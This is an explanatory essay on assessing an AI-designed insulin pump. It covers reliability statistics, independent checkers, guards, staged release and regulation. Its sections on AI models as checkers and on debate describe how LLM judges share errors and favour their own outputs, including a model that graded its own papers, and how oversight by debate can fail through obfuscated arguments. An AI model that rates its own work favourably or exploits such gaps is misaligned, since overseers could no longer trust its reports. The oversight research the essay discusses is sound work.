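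*Accelerated ageing* compresses years of wear into weeks or months. If the valve opens twelve times an hour, it will open about a million times in ten years, and a machine that opens it once a second can reproduce that in twelve days. But twelve days is too short for much corrosion. Engineers can speed up corrosion and similar chemical changes with heat, and a common rule of thumb is that every extra 10 °C doubles the rate. At 57 °C, ten years of these changes would take two and a half years. But heat also damages insulin, so the valve might clog in a way it never would inside a person. If the engineers used water instead, they could miss a clog that does happen in people.

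Counting a milder failure that occurs more often can also help. Suppose that for each fatal overdose there are 100 smaller ones that the wearer survives. To show that fatal overdoses occur less than once in 100 million hours, testers then need to show that all overdoses, fatal or not, occur less than about once in a million hours, which takes about 3 million pump-hours instead of 300 million. This reduction depends entirely on the ratio of 100 to 1. If the channel cracks suddenly, with no small leaks first, both the ratio and the conclusion drawn from it are wrong.

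*Withheld tests*, which use conditions the assessor keeps secret until the design is final, are the best protection against tuning. They can expose a design that, like some of the quantum-optics programs, works only in the cases used to develop it. Once the company has seen the results and revised the valve, the old conditions are no longer a fair test, so the assessor needs new ones for every submission.

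### Proteins that bound their targets

In protein design, researchers already rely on laboratory tests rather than the model's assurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes experiments that included designing minibinders, which are very small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on another protein (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*). GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test, and a partner company, Onava, made the proteins.

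Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the successes by target protein: 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the overall rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. That comparison is rough unless the targets and laboratory methods were equally demanding.

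Onava could measure each protein, so nobody needed to assume that a design worked because it had reached the laboratory. That assumption would have been wrong about nine times in ten. The 287 failures hurt no one, and the 35 successes are useful even though the model's methods are opaque. A few hundred tests are also plenty to measure a success rate this high. If the designs count as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 15%.

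Smaller changes worked much better. In a second experiment, the model redesigned only the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound their target. In another set, 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of medical antibodies (66%) could still bind. These results fit Littlewood and Strigini's advice to change a trusted design as little as possible. The pump company could ask the model to improve a familiar valve instead of inventing a new one.

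### From binding to a medicine

Binding shows that a protein performs one function, not that it is safe. As oaoage notes, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety are still to come. A protein that binds its target may also bind something else in the body or provoke an immune reaction. Binding the intended target can also cause harm. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412, which bound its intended target on immune cells and triggered a reaction that caused organ failure. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

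Animal toxicity studies usually come before human trials. Researchers give animals a range of doses, some far above what people will receive, to find out which organs the drug harms and what dose is safe to try first in people. TGN1412 shows that animals can be a poor guide, especially for a protein that acts differently on human cells, so human trials start small. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual size of each trial phase and the share of drugs that move on from it. The last column applies the 3/n rule to a harm that no participant suffers, assuming that all participants receive the drug.

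| Phase | Participants | Main questions | Share that move on | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% | 3 in 100, with 100 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | About 33% | 1 in 100, with 300 people |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe on a larger scale? | 25–30% | 1 in 1,000, with 3,000 people |

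On these figures, only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Most of the others had presumably looked good in the laboratory, since someone paid for a trial.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-designed medicine by October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA expects to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-designed is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Approval would therefore be good evidence about zasocitinib but weaker evidence about what AI can design.

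*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials. These drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but the advantage may not last into later phases, possibly because phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose. AI may be better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at finding ones that cure a disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug failed to move beyond an early-stage trial.

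A trial on the scale of phase 3 would also be valuable for the pump, because real wearers run, catch fevers and skip dinner. But if 3,000 people wore it for a year and nobody had a fatal overdose, the 95% upper bound on the rate of fatal overdoses would be about 1.1 × 10^-7 per hour, still eleven times the target. The assessor has to make up the difference with proofs, calculations and reviews, and they can do so only if they don't all miss the same fault.

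## Choosing independent checkers

By this point the assessor may have a proof for the dosing software, calculations and a review for the valve, and test results for the finished pump. How much these add up to depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose checkers A and B each miss 5% of the flaws in pump designs. If their mistakes are unrelated, B misses 5% of what A missed, so 0.25% of flaws get past both. If B misses half of what A missed, 2.5% get past both. That is ten times as many, although neither checker has become any worse. In general,

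P(both miss a flaw) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it, given that A did).

Of the 1,000 designs in the earlier example, 100 are unsafe. A design that passes one outside check is safe with probability 99.4%. Passing a second check of the same quality raises that to about 99.97% if the two checks' errors are independent, but only to about 99.7% if the second check passes half of the unsafe designs that the first passed. In both cases, the second check also rejects about 43 safe designs that the first passed.

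An assessor can estimate the last term in the formula by planting flaws and testing B on the ones A misses, but this takes a lot of flaws. If the company plants 200, A misses about 10, and a checker who misses a fifth of such flaws on average would still catch all 10 about one time in nine. To show with 95% confidence that B misses fewer than 5% of such flaws, the assessor needs B to catch 59 out of 59, and the company has to plant about 1,180 flaws to get 59 that A misses.

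### Why separate people make the same mistakes

Checkers can miss the same flaws without communicating, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose 90% of flaws are obvious and 10% are subtle. A and B always catch the obvious ones, and each has an even chance of catching a subtle one. Each then misses 5% of all flaws, and both miss 2.5%. This is the bad case above, even though neither has influenced the other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves the general result that, if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than the product of their failure rates would predict.

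Knight and Leveson (1986) measured the effect in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers hoped to make critical software very reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All of them used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

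Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the mistakes were in geometry, where several programmers overlooked the same awkward arrangements of points.

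Extra versions did improve reliability in this experiment, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they are pointless. By the published counts, if you picked three of the programs at random, at least two would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, a failure rate 19 times lower than that of one program. However, if the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about one in a million, so multiplying the programs' failure rates would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

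Using different methods can catch more flaws than using different people. In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed that if what is hard for one method is easy for another, the two can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In the example above, if the flaws that are subtle for A are all obvious to B, no flaw gets past both. For the pump, a proof can expose the clock reset and an ageing machine might reveal a crack in the valve, but neither would find both. It therefore makes sense to choose new checkers that are good at finding what the existing ones tend to miss.

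### What the checkers must not share

| What two checkers share | How both could miss the same flaw in the pump |
|---|---|
| Money | The company pays both, and they know it will not rehire whoever reports more problems. |
| Information | Both read a summary that leaves out the simulation in which the valve stuck at 40 °C. |
| Tools | Both calculate the flow with the simulator that the model used to design the valve. |
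| Training data | Two AI models learned from the same textbooks, none of which covers branching channels. |
| Method | Both inspect the drawing, and neither cuts open a worn valve. |

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides unusually good evidence about how checkers are paid. It describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show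 how much the source of the money mattered by itself, but all of the changes could be copied for the pump's assessor.

A checker can be independent in one respect and not in another. The China Classification Society may have relied on the foundation designers' own simulations, and two separately written proof checkers accepted the same false proof. Checkers can also lose independence during the work. A reviewer who reads a colleague's favourable report before looking at the valve may partly repeat its conclusions, so each checker should submit written findings before seeing anyone else's.

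### AI models as checkers

A second AI model can check the pump cheaply and may have been trained on every published paper on valves, but the designing model was probably trained on the same papers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

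The 60% measures how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it can't go directly into the calculation at the start of this section. But it does suggest that an assessor who uses another company's model isn't getting a fully independent opinion. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

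Models can also favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to judge summaries of news articles. The models preferred their own, and training them to recognise their own writing better made the preference stronger. It is hard to tell this bias from a real difference in quality, as it was when GPT-6 Astra graded its own scientific papers. All three studies of shared errors and self-preference used older models, so their exact figures may not apply to current ones.

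A single mistake can also affect several outputs of the same model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October and that three have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Because they shared the error, they were not independent evidence for one another.

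Errors that the checker shares with the designer weaken its approvals much more than its warnings, because people can confirm a reported flaw, such as the clock reset, for themselves. An assessor should therefore give the checking model the drawing and a different simulator from the designer's, but not the designer's argument, and ask it for flaws that people can reproduce.

### Debate between models

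In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way for a weak judge to supervise strong models. Two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge decides who wins. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge only has to understand the single point that ends up deciding the dispute, not the whole valve.

Experiments give some support to this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, though the judge could see verified quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including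 mathematics and code. Debate worked better than letting one adviser argue for an answer that might be wrong. But where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. That is discouraging for the pump, because debaters would have no text to quote that establishes the valve's condition in its ninth year.

A long argument can also contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a model argues that the channel will last ten years by dividing its wall into 10,000 patches and giving a calculation for each, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may have good reason to think the valve will crack without knowing which calculation is wrong. If it picks one at random for the judge to examine, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the wrong calculation. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody finds an error,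 because that would rule out sound arguments too. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this difficulty, which human debaters had run into on physics questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and labels its estimate too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The estimator doesn't have to find the bad patch. If it gives each of 10,000 patches a 99.99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

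The paper proves that honesty wins under certain assumptions. An important one is that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The patch argument badly violates this assumption. If the estimator had given 99.9999% instead, the chance that every patch is right would have been 99%, and no judge could tell those two estimates apart. The prover would need an argument with more slack, for example that the wall is thick enough to survive several bad patches. The theorem is also about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well real models would do.

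### The lattice papers of November 2026

Cryptographers recently had to combine a machine-checked proof with expert judgement very quickly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers that unreleased Claude models had produced on lattice cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

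A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is fast with the secret key and, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow without it, even for a future quantum computer. Structured lattices repeat a pattern, which makes the encryption faster but might help an attacker. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. Three of the papers strengthen confidence in unstructured lattices, and the fourth describes a quantum attack on certain structured ones.

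A security proof for a cryptosystem usually shows that breaking it would require solving another problem that mathematicians believe is hard, but nobody has proved that the other problem is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) makes this objection to a 2012 paper that promised "very strong hardness guarantees" for one structured system, because the paper's proof assumes that problems on a kind of structured lattice are hard.

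The attack is *quasi-polynomial*, which means that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than exponentially as the repeating pattern gets longer. We can infer little from this about its speed at any particular length. Suppose, with invented constants, that for a pattern of length n the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 8,192, the new attack is far faster, taking 2^2,704 steps against 2^4,096. At n = 256, it takes 2^1,024 steps against 2^128, so it is useless. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, and they reach higher security levels by adding more patterns rather than lengthening them.

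The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day the papers came out. CIRG estimates that using the findings to break even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. NIST (2026), the US agency behind the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards.

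The proofs and the experts answered different questions:

| Question | What answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the attack solve the stated problem in the stated time? | The proof checker, for the statements written in Lean |
| Do those statements match what the papers claim? | People reading both |
| How much would it cost to break ML-KEM today? | CIRG's estimate |
| Will somebody improve the attack enough to matter? | Expert opinion, which is still open |
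| Should organisations keep adopting the standards? | CIRG's and NIST's recommendations |

It is easy to forget to check whether the Lean statements match the papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post by DeMillo, warns that formal correctness doesn't make the Lean version equivalent to every published claim, and links to a file in Anthropic's own repository on departures from the papers. CIRG mentions in a footnote that it used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. If those models have the same weaknesses as Claude, they could have missed the same shortcut. This matters less because the margin is so large. Even a shortcut that halved the exponent would leave the attack above 2^500 operations. The pump has no such margin, so a similar shared error could change the verdict on it.

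The experts agreed that the standards are safe for now but disagreed about the future. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the standards' keys and expects the matter to take "weeks or months to sort out, not days". Otto reports that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the labs have been looking for attacks on these standards and this is the best they found.

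Valsorda's argument is reasonable, but the value of a failed search as evidence depends on the effort put into it. CIRG counts Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as part of its evidence for them, but it also asks AI labs to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A pump company whose AI reviewers found no flaws should have to disclose the same details.

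The panel wasn't fully independent. Two of its members, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, co-wrote the 2012 paper criticised on the cr.yp.to blog, and NIST was assessing standards it had chosen itself. A competent panel would be hard to assemble without such people, because the few who understand the attack tend to be the ones who built the systems. CIRG also recommended standards based on more diverse designs, even at some loss of efficiency, which is one sign of good faith. Publication helps more, because anyone who distrusts the panel can read the same proofs.

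Outsiders can't do this with a separate set of weaknesses that emerged the same week. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that both companies had found flaws in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet and had reported them to the US government. The companies described the flaws as unrelated to the lattice papers and no immediate threat. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't say which systems the flaws affect and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. Secrecy may be justified, since publishing a flaw also helps attackers, but for now everyone else has to take the companies and the government at their word.

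### Terms for outside evaluators

Most of what an assessor wants to know about a design AI, including its training record and discarded designs, is also secret. The largest AI companies have begun to let outsiders see such material, and their terms of access are a useful starting point for assessing the pump.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and compares them to examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal states).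 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are much better than a company's summary of its own tests, but small differences in wording could matter a lot. An "agreed scope" excludes whatever the company didn't agree to. Nearly everything about how a company trains a model is confidential, so a right to redact confidential information could be broad in practice. Even if the company can only delay a report, not block it, a report that comes out a month after the pump's approval is of little use to the first patients. METR also works inside both companies, so if its methods miss a problem, both sets of results may miss it.

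For the pump, the assessor's team should be able to question the design model directly, as well as read its reasoning and logs. The model's developer could reasonably redact trade secrets from the report, as long as the report marks each redaction and the team states whether the hidden material would change its conclusion. The team should finish before the approval decision, and its fee should not depend on the result. Checkers who work in the developer's office for years may start to share its views, so the assessor should replace some of them regularly and have at least one who has never worked there.

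## Approving, limiting or refusing the technology

Once the checkers have reported, the assessor has to turn their findings into a decision. It helps to set each part of the pump's safety claim beside the evidence for it. Suppose the company has fixed the clock and the results, all invented, are as follows:

| Part of the claim | Check | What it established | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software never commands more than 3 units in an hour | Formal proof, accepted by three checkers | True for every sequence of requests | Memory faults, and whether 3 units is safe for this wearer |
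| A new valve delivers at most 10% more than commanded | Two simulators, expert review, measured prototypes | True at every pressure and temperature tested | Conditions that nobody tested |
| The valve stays within 10% for ten years | A million openings on an ageing machine | No cracks from repeated opening | Corrosion, clumped insulin and other slow changes |
| The sensor never reads more than 20% too high | Records from sensors in use | False in one hour out of 10,000 | Deaths from this cause at ten times the target rate |
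| Fewer than one fatal overdose per 100 million hours | 340 pumps on a bench for a year, with no failures | Fewer than about one per million hours | A factor of 100 |

Strong rows can't make up for a weak one, because any of these causes can kill a wearer. The rates also add up. If the software, the valve and the sensor each caused one fatal overdose per 100 million hours, the pump would cause three and miss its target, even though each part looked good enough by itself.

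### The possible verdicts

| Verdict | When it is justified | Where the pump stands |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Every part of the claim has strong enough evidence, and a named person accepts the residual risk | Not justified |
| Approve with a guard | The remaining doubts concern a harm that a simple, separately verified part can stop | Possible for leaks through the valve |
| Approve for limited use | The evidence covers some people, conditions or years, and somebody can halt use in time | Possible for healthy adults, for three years |
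| Ask for more | Somebody can name evidence or a change that would alter the verdict, and the company could realistically supply it | Necessary for the sensor |
| Refuse | The design has a fatal flaw that nobody can fix, or no available check, guard or limit would protect people if it were unsafe | Justified for the ten-year life |

An assessor can combine these verdicts. For the pump, the assessor could reasonably ask for a second sensor, then approve a guarded version for a small number of adults, and refuse the ten-year claim. An assessor who asks for more evidence should say what result would be enough. Otherwise the company can run tests for years without learning that the assessor would never have approved the design.

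Limits on use also have to hold in practice. Shaw warns that people tend to give successful products new responsibilities. Doctors who like the pump may start giving it to teenagers, for whom the company has no evidence.

### Putting a guard around the valve

A *guard* is a simple, separately verified component that keeps a complex one within safe limits. Guards are central to how Bloomfield and Rushby would assure systems that contain AI. They don't think anyone can currently show that an opaque AI component is free of dangerous faults, so they try to make safety depend on it as little as possible. One of their examples is an AI-controlled aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays, so nobody has to understand how the AI flies the aircraft.

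The company could treat the pump's unexplained valve the same way, by putting a dose limiter between the insulin reservoir and the valve. The limiter has a chamber that holds half a unit, and a timer with its own battery that refills the chamber at most once every 12 minutes. The valve can then pass at most 3 units in any hour (the half unit in the chamber at the start plus five refills), even if the channel has cracked from end to end.

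An hourly limit of 3 units still allows 24 units over an eight-hour night, easily a fatal overdose. The limiter therefore also compares each refill with the doses the software commanded. When the chamber needs a second consecutive refill that those doses don't account for, the limiter shuts off the reservoir and sounds an alarm. With this check, a fast leak releases about one unit before the insulin stops.

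The limiter reduces how much testing the valve needs. Without it, the company has to show that dangerous leaks occur less than once in 100 million hours, which takes 300 million hours of testing. With it, a leak is fatal only if both the valve and the limiter fail. Suppose the valve leaks dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the limiter fails to stop one leak in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together once in a billion hours, a tenth of the target rate. The company can support the valve's figure with 300,000 pump-hours of testing (about 34 pumps for a year) and the limiter's with 30,000 simulated leaks, as long as no test ends in a failure.

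Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of multiplication simplistic because some circumstances can make both parts fail at once. A blow to the abdomen, for example, might crack the valve and jam the limiter. They have more confidence in a guard so simple that people can be nearly sure it has no faults. The limiter should therefore be simple enough for an engineer to take apart and list every way it could fail, which nobody can do for the branching channel.

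Although the limiter is reliable, it isn't suited to running the pump, because it can recognise too much insulin but can't work out how much a wearer needs. Its only response, stopping the insulin, is also crude, since a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without it. Whether a reliable backup should run the system itself is similar to a question on the research list in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

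Nuclear plants add a layer of protection that acts before their crude safety systems do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that corrects it if it drifts towards danger, and a shutdown system that stops it if the correction fails. Safety depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Similarly, the pump's software could reduce doses when blood sugar falls unexpectedly, so that the limiter rarely has to cut off the insulin.

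### Harms that the limiter can't prevent

The limiter controls how much liquid leaves the reservoir. Like the software's cap, it can't protect a child for whom 3 units is too much, or a wearer whose clinic used stronger insulin. A leak too slow to trigger the shutoff can continue for weeks, though the dosing software may compensate by commanding less insulin. The limiter can also stop the flow by mistake and leave the wearer without insulin, so the company needs new evidence for its second claim, about too little insulin.

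A false sensor reading is harder to guard against. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same picture of the road will miss the pedestrian too. Likewise, a guard that checks the pump's doses against the original sensor will approve a dose based on a false reading. The second sensor should work differently, so that paracetamol doesn't cause false readings in both.

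More sensors help only if the system combines their readings well. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the system kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it never correctly predicted her path. For the pump, a simple rule is safer, such as using the lower of the two readings and sounding an alarm when they differ by more than 20%.

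Sometimes changing the job is easier than building a better guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't need to recognise other traffic. Similarly, the pump could supply only the steady background insulin people need between meals, while wearers inject their own mealtime doses. The company could then set the limit at perhaps 1 unit an hour, but the pump would be less convenient.

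### Releasing the pump in stages

Suppose the company implants 100 guarded pumps for 90 days and nobody has a fatal overdose. By the 3/n rule, those 216,000 pump-hours put the upper bound on the fatal overdose rate at about 1.4 × 10^-5 per hour, roughly 1,400 times the target. Pumps with 100 times the target rate would cause only 0.2 deaths on average in that time, so they would probably pass this stage too.

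The stage is still useful for finding common problems, such as an alarm that people sleep through or a refill port that nurses can't find. Any problem that affects at least 3% of wearers has a 95% chance of turning up. The stage also runs every pump past 49.7 days, when the old clock would have reset, in wearers who catch fevers and skip meals.

It also tests the assumptions behind the safety case. If the valve leaks dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the limiter should shut off about two pumps because of leaks. If the limiter shuts off ten, the valve is much worse than the company thought, even if nobody has come to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call measurements like this *safety performance indicators*. For a self-driving car, one indicator could be how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian, which gives a warning well before a collision. The company should decide before the release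 what indicator values would make it stop.

Later stages provide stronger evidence, but they also put more people at risk. The table considers each stage separately.

| Stage | Pump-hours | Upper bound if nobody dies | Expected deaths if the pump is 10 times worse than the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pumps for 90 days | 216,000 | 1,400 times the target | 0.02 |
| 1,000 pumps for a year | 8.8 million | 34 times the target | 0.9 |
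| 10,000 pumps for a year | 88 million | 3.4 times the target | 9 |

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that staged release exposes early users to more risk than later ones. They consider it ethical if the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage, which requires good grounds for confidence before the first stage begins. For the pump, the limiter would provide most of those grounds.

Slow wear has to be handled separately. If the first 100 valves cracked in their ninth year, and the company had implanted 100,000 more in the two years after the first release, it would have only a year or two to remove them all by surgery. The company should remove the first pumps after three years, cut the valves open, and ask for a longer approved life only if the channels show little wear.

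When a stage reveals a fault, it is sometimes better to keep operating while repairing it than to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. That result depends on the faults being survivable and on people reporting them promptly, as airlines must.

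### When a small release isn't small

Staging works for the pump because a failure in one wearer leaves the others unharmed and gives the company time to act. It doesn't work for technology that multiplies, because nobody can recall the first release and it effectively becomes the full release. If someone releases 100 engineered bacteria that double every hour, there will be more than a billion a day later, as long as food lasts.

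With other technologies, the warning comes too late. A longer trial of chlorofluorocarbons in a few thousand refrigerators wouldn't have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, because the damage depended on the total amount in the atmosphere. Many devices can also fail at the same moment. Some older software counts the seconds since 1970 in a 32-bit number that reaches its limit on 19 January 2038. If the pump used that clock, every pump would fail on that date, and years of successful stages would give no warning of it.

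Bloomfield and Rushby likewise limit "learning by doing" to failures that society can tolerate. For irreversible harms, they would use the same monitoring methods to detect near misses before a system reaches a critical stage. An assessor of a technology that could cause such harm has to rely on evidence gathered before its release, or somewhere it can't escape, such as a sealed laboratory. If that evidence isn't strong enough, the assessor should refuse approval, because even limited use could cause irreversible harm.

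### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Regulators approve medicines without requiring an explanation of how they work. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), written by the European Medicines Agency with its US counterpart, the FDA, bases authorisation on demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety, with benefits that outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) accordingly covers AI that produces evidence for approval, for example to reduce the number of animal studies, but not AI that discovers drugs. A company has to define the question, the AI's role in answering it, and the risk of relying on the AI. It then plans how to show that the AI is credible in that role, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the AI is adequate.

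FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes this guidance as still a draft, although the agency's drug centre had received more than 500 submissions with AI components by 2023. The draft says its recommendations may also be relevant to devices used with drugs, which would include the insulin pump. Under this approach, the company wouldn't have to explain how a model invented the valve. But if it used a model's prediction of wear instead of an ageing test, it would have to show that such predictions are reliable.

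Aviation has traditionally expected more explanation. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA acknowledges that conventional safety methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that this assumption is hard to extend to AI. The roadmap mostly covers AI on board aircraft, and the FAA wants companies to gain experience with low-risk uses first. *BWB and AI*, a commentary by the consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no specific FAA rule for aircraft that AI helps to design. It predicts that the FAA will treat the AI's output as ordinary design data that must meet existing safety requirements.

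The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a position close to the argument for checking the design instead of the designer. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. A company that relies on the output without such verification would have to qualify the tool, with more evidence for higher risks. EASA also insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It published detailed proposals on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and further guidance for comment in June 2026, so European rules may soon be more specific.

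Nuclear regulators rely heavily on layers of protection and on evidence that each layer works. Long-standing US rules let the designer of a novel reactor demonstrate its safety features by analysis, testing, experience or a combination of these. They also require either enough data to check the analytical tools or tests on a prototype plant. A cooling-system valve with an unexplained design could in principle pass, but only if the company had tested it over the relevant range of conditions, including accidents.

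So far, AI has been used in nuclear licensing mainly for paperwork. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an AI tool turned preliminary safety documents into a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, work that would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewer compared the result to a first draft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses AI to support its reviews. If similar models write the application and help to review it, they may miss the same errors.

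Medicines regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works partly because, for a serious disease, they can accept harm at rates that a trial can measure. Aviation's safety target is far too strict for a trial to confirm, so aircraft designers have to explain why a design is safe as well as test it. The pump is used with a medicine, but its safety target is much closer to an aircraft's, so its assessor can't cite lithium or anaesthetics as a precedent for approving the valve on trial results alone.

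### Who answers for a failure

The FAA states that an AI "is not accountable for anything", and that companies are responsible for their products and their compliance however they produced the evidence. US device rules hold the pump company responsible in the same way, so it can't blame the model if the valve cracks. The assessor is responsible only for whether the evidence justified the approval at the time. A hospital that fills the pump with the wrong insulin is partly to blame.

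A company may be legally responsible for a design it doesn't fully understand. When an ordinary valve fails, its designer can usually tell whether the factory made one bad part or every valve has the same weakness. With the branching channel, nobody may be able to tell, but the company still has to decide whether to recall 100,000 implants. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2026) sets out how companies seeking approval for a new airliner should identify safety-critical information. A similar duty for AI-designed products should require companies to list the safety-critical parts that nobody can explain.

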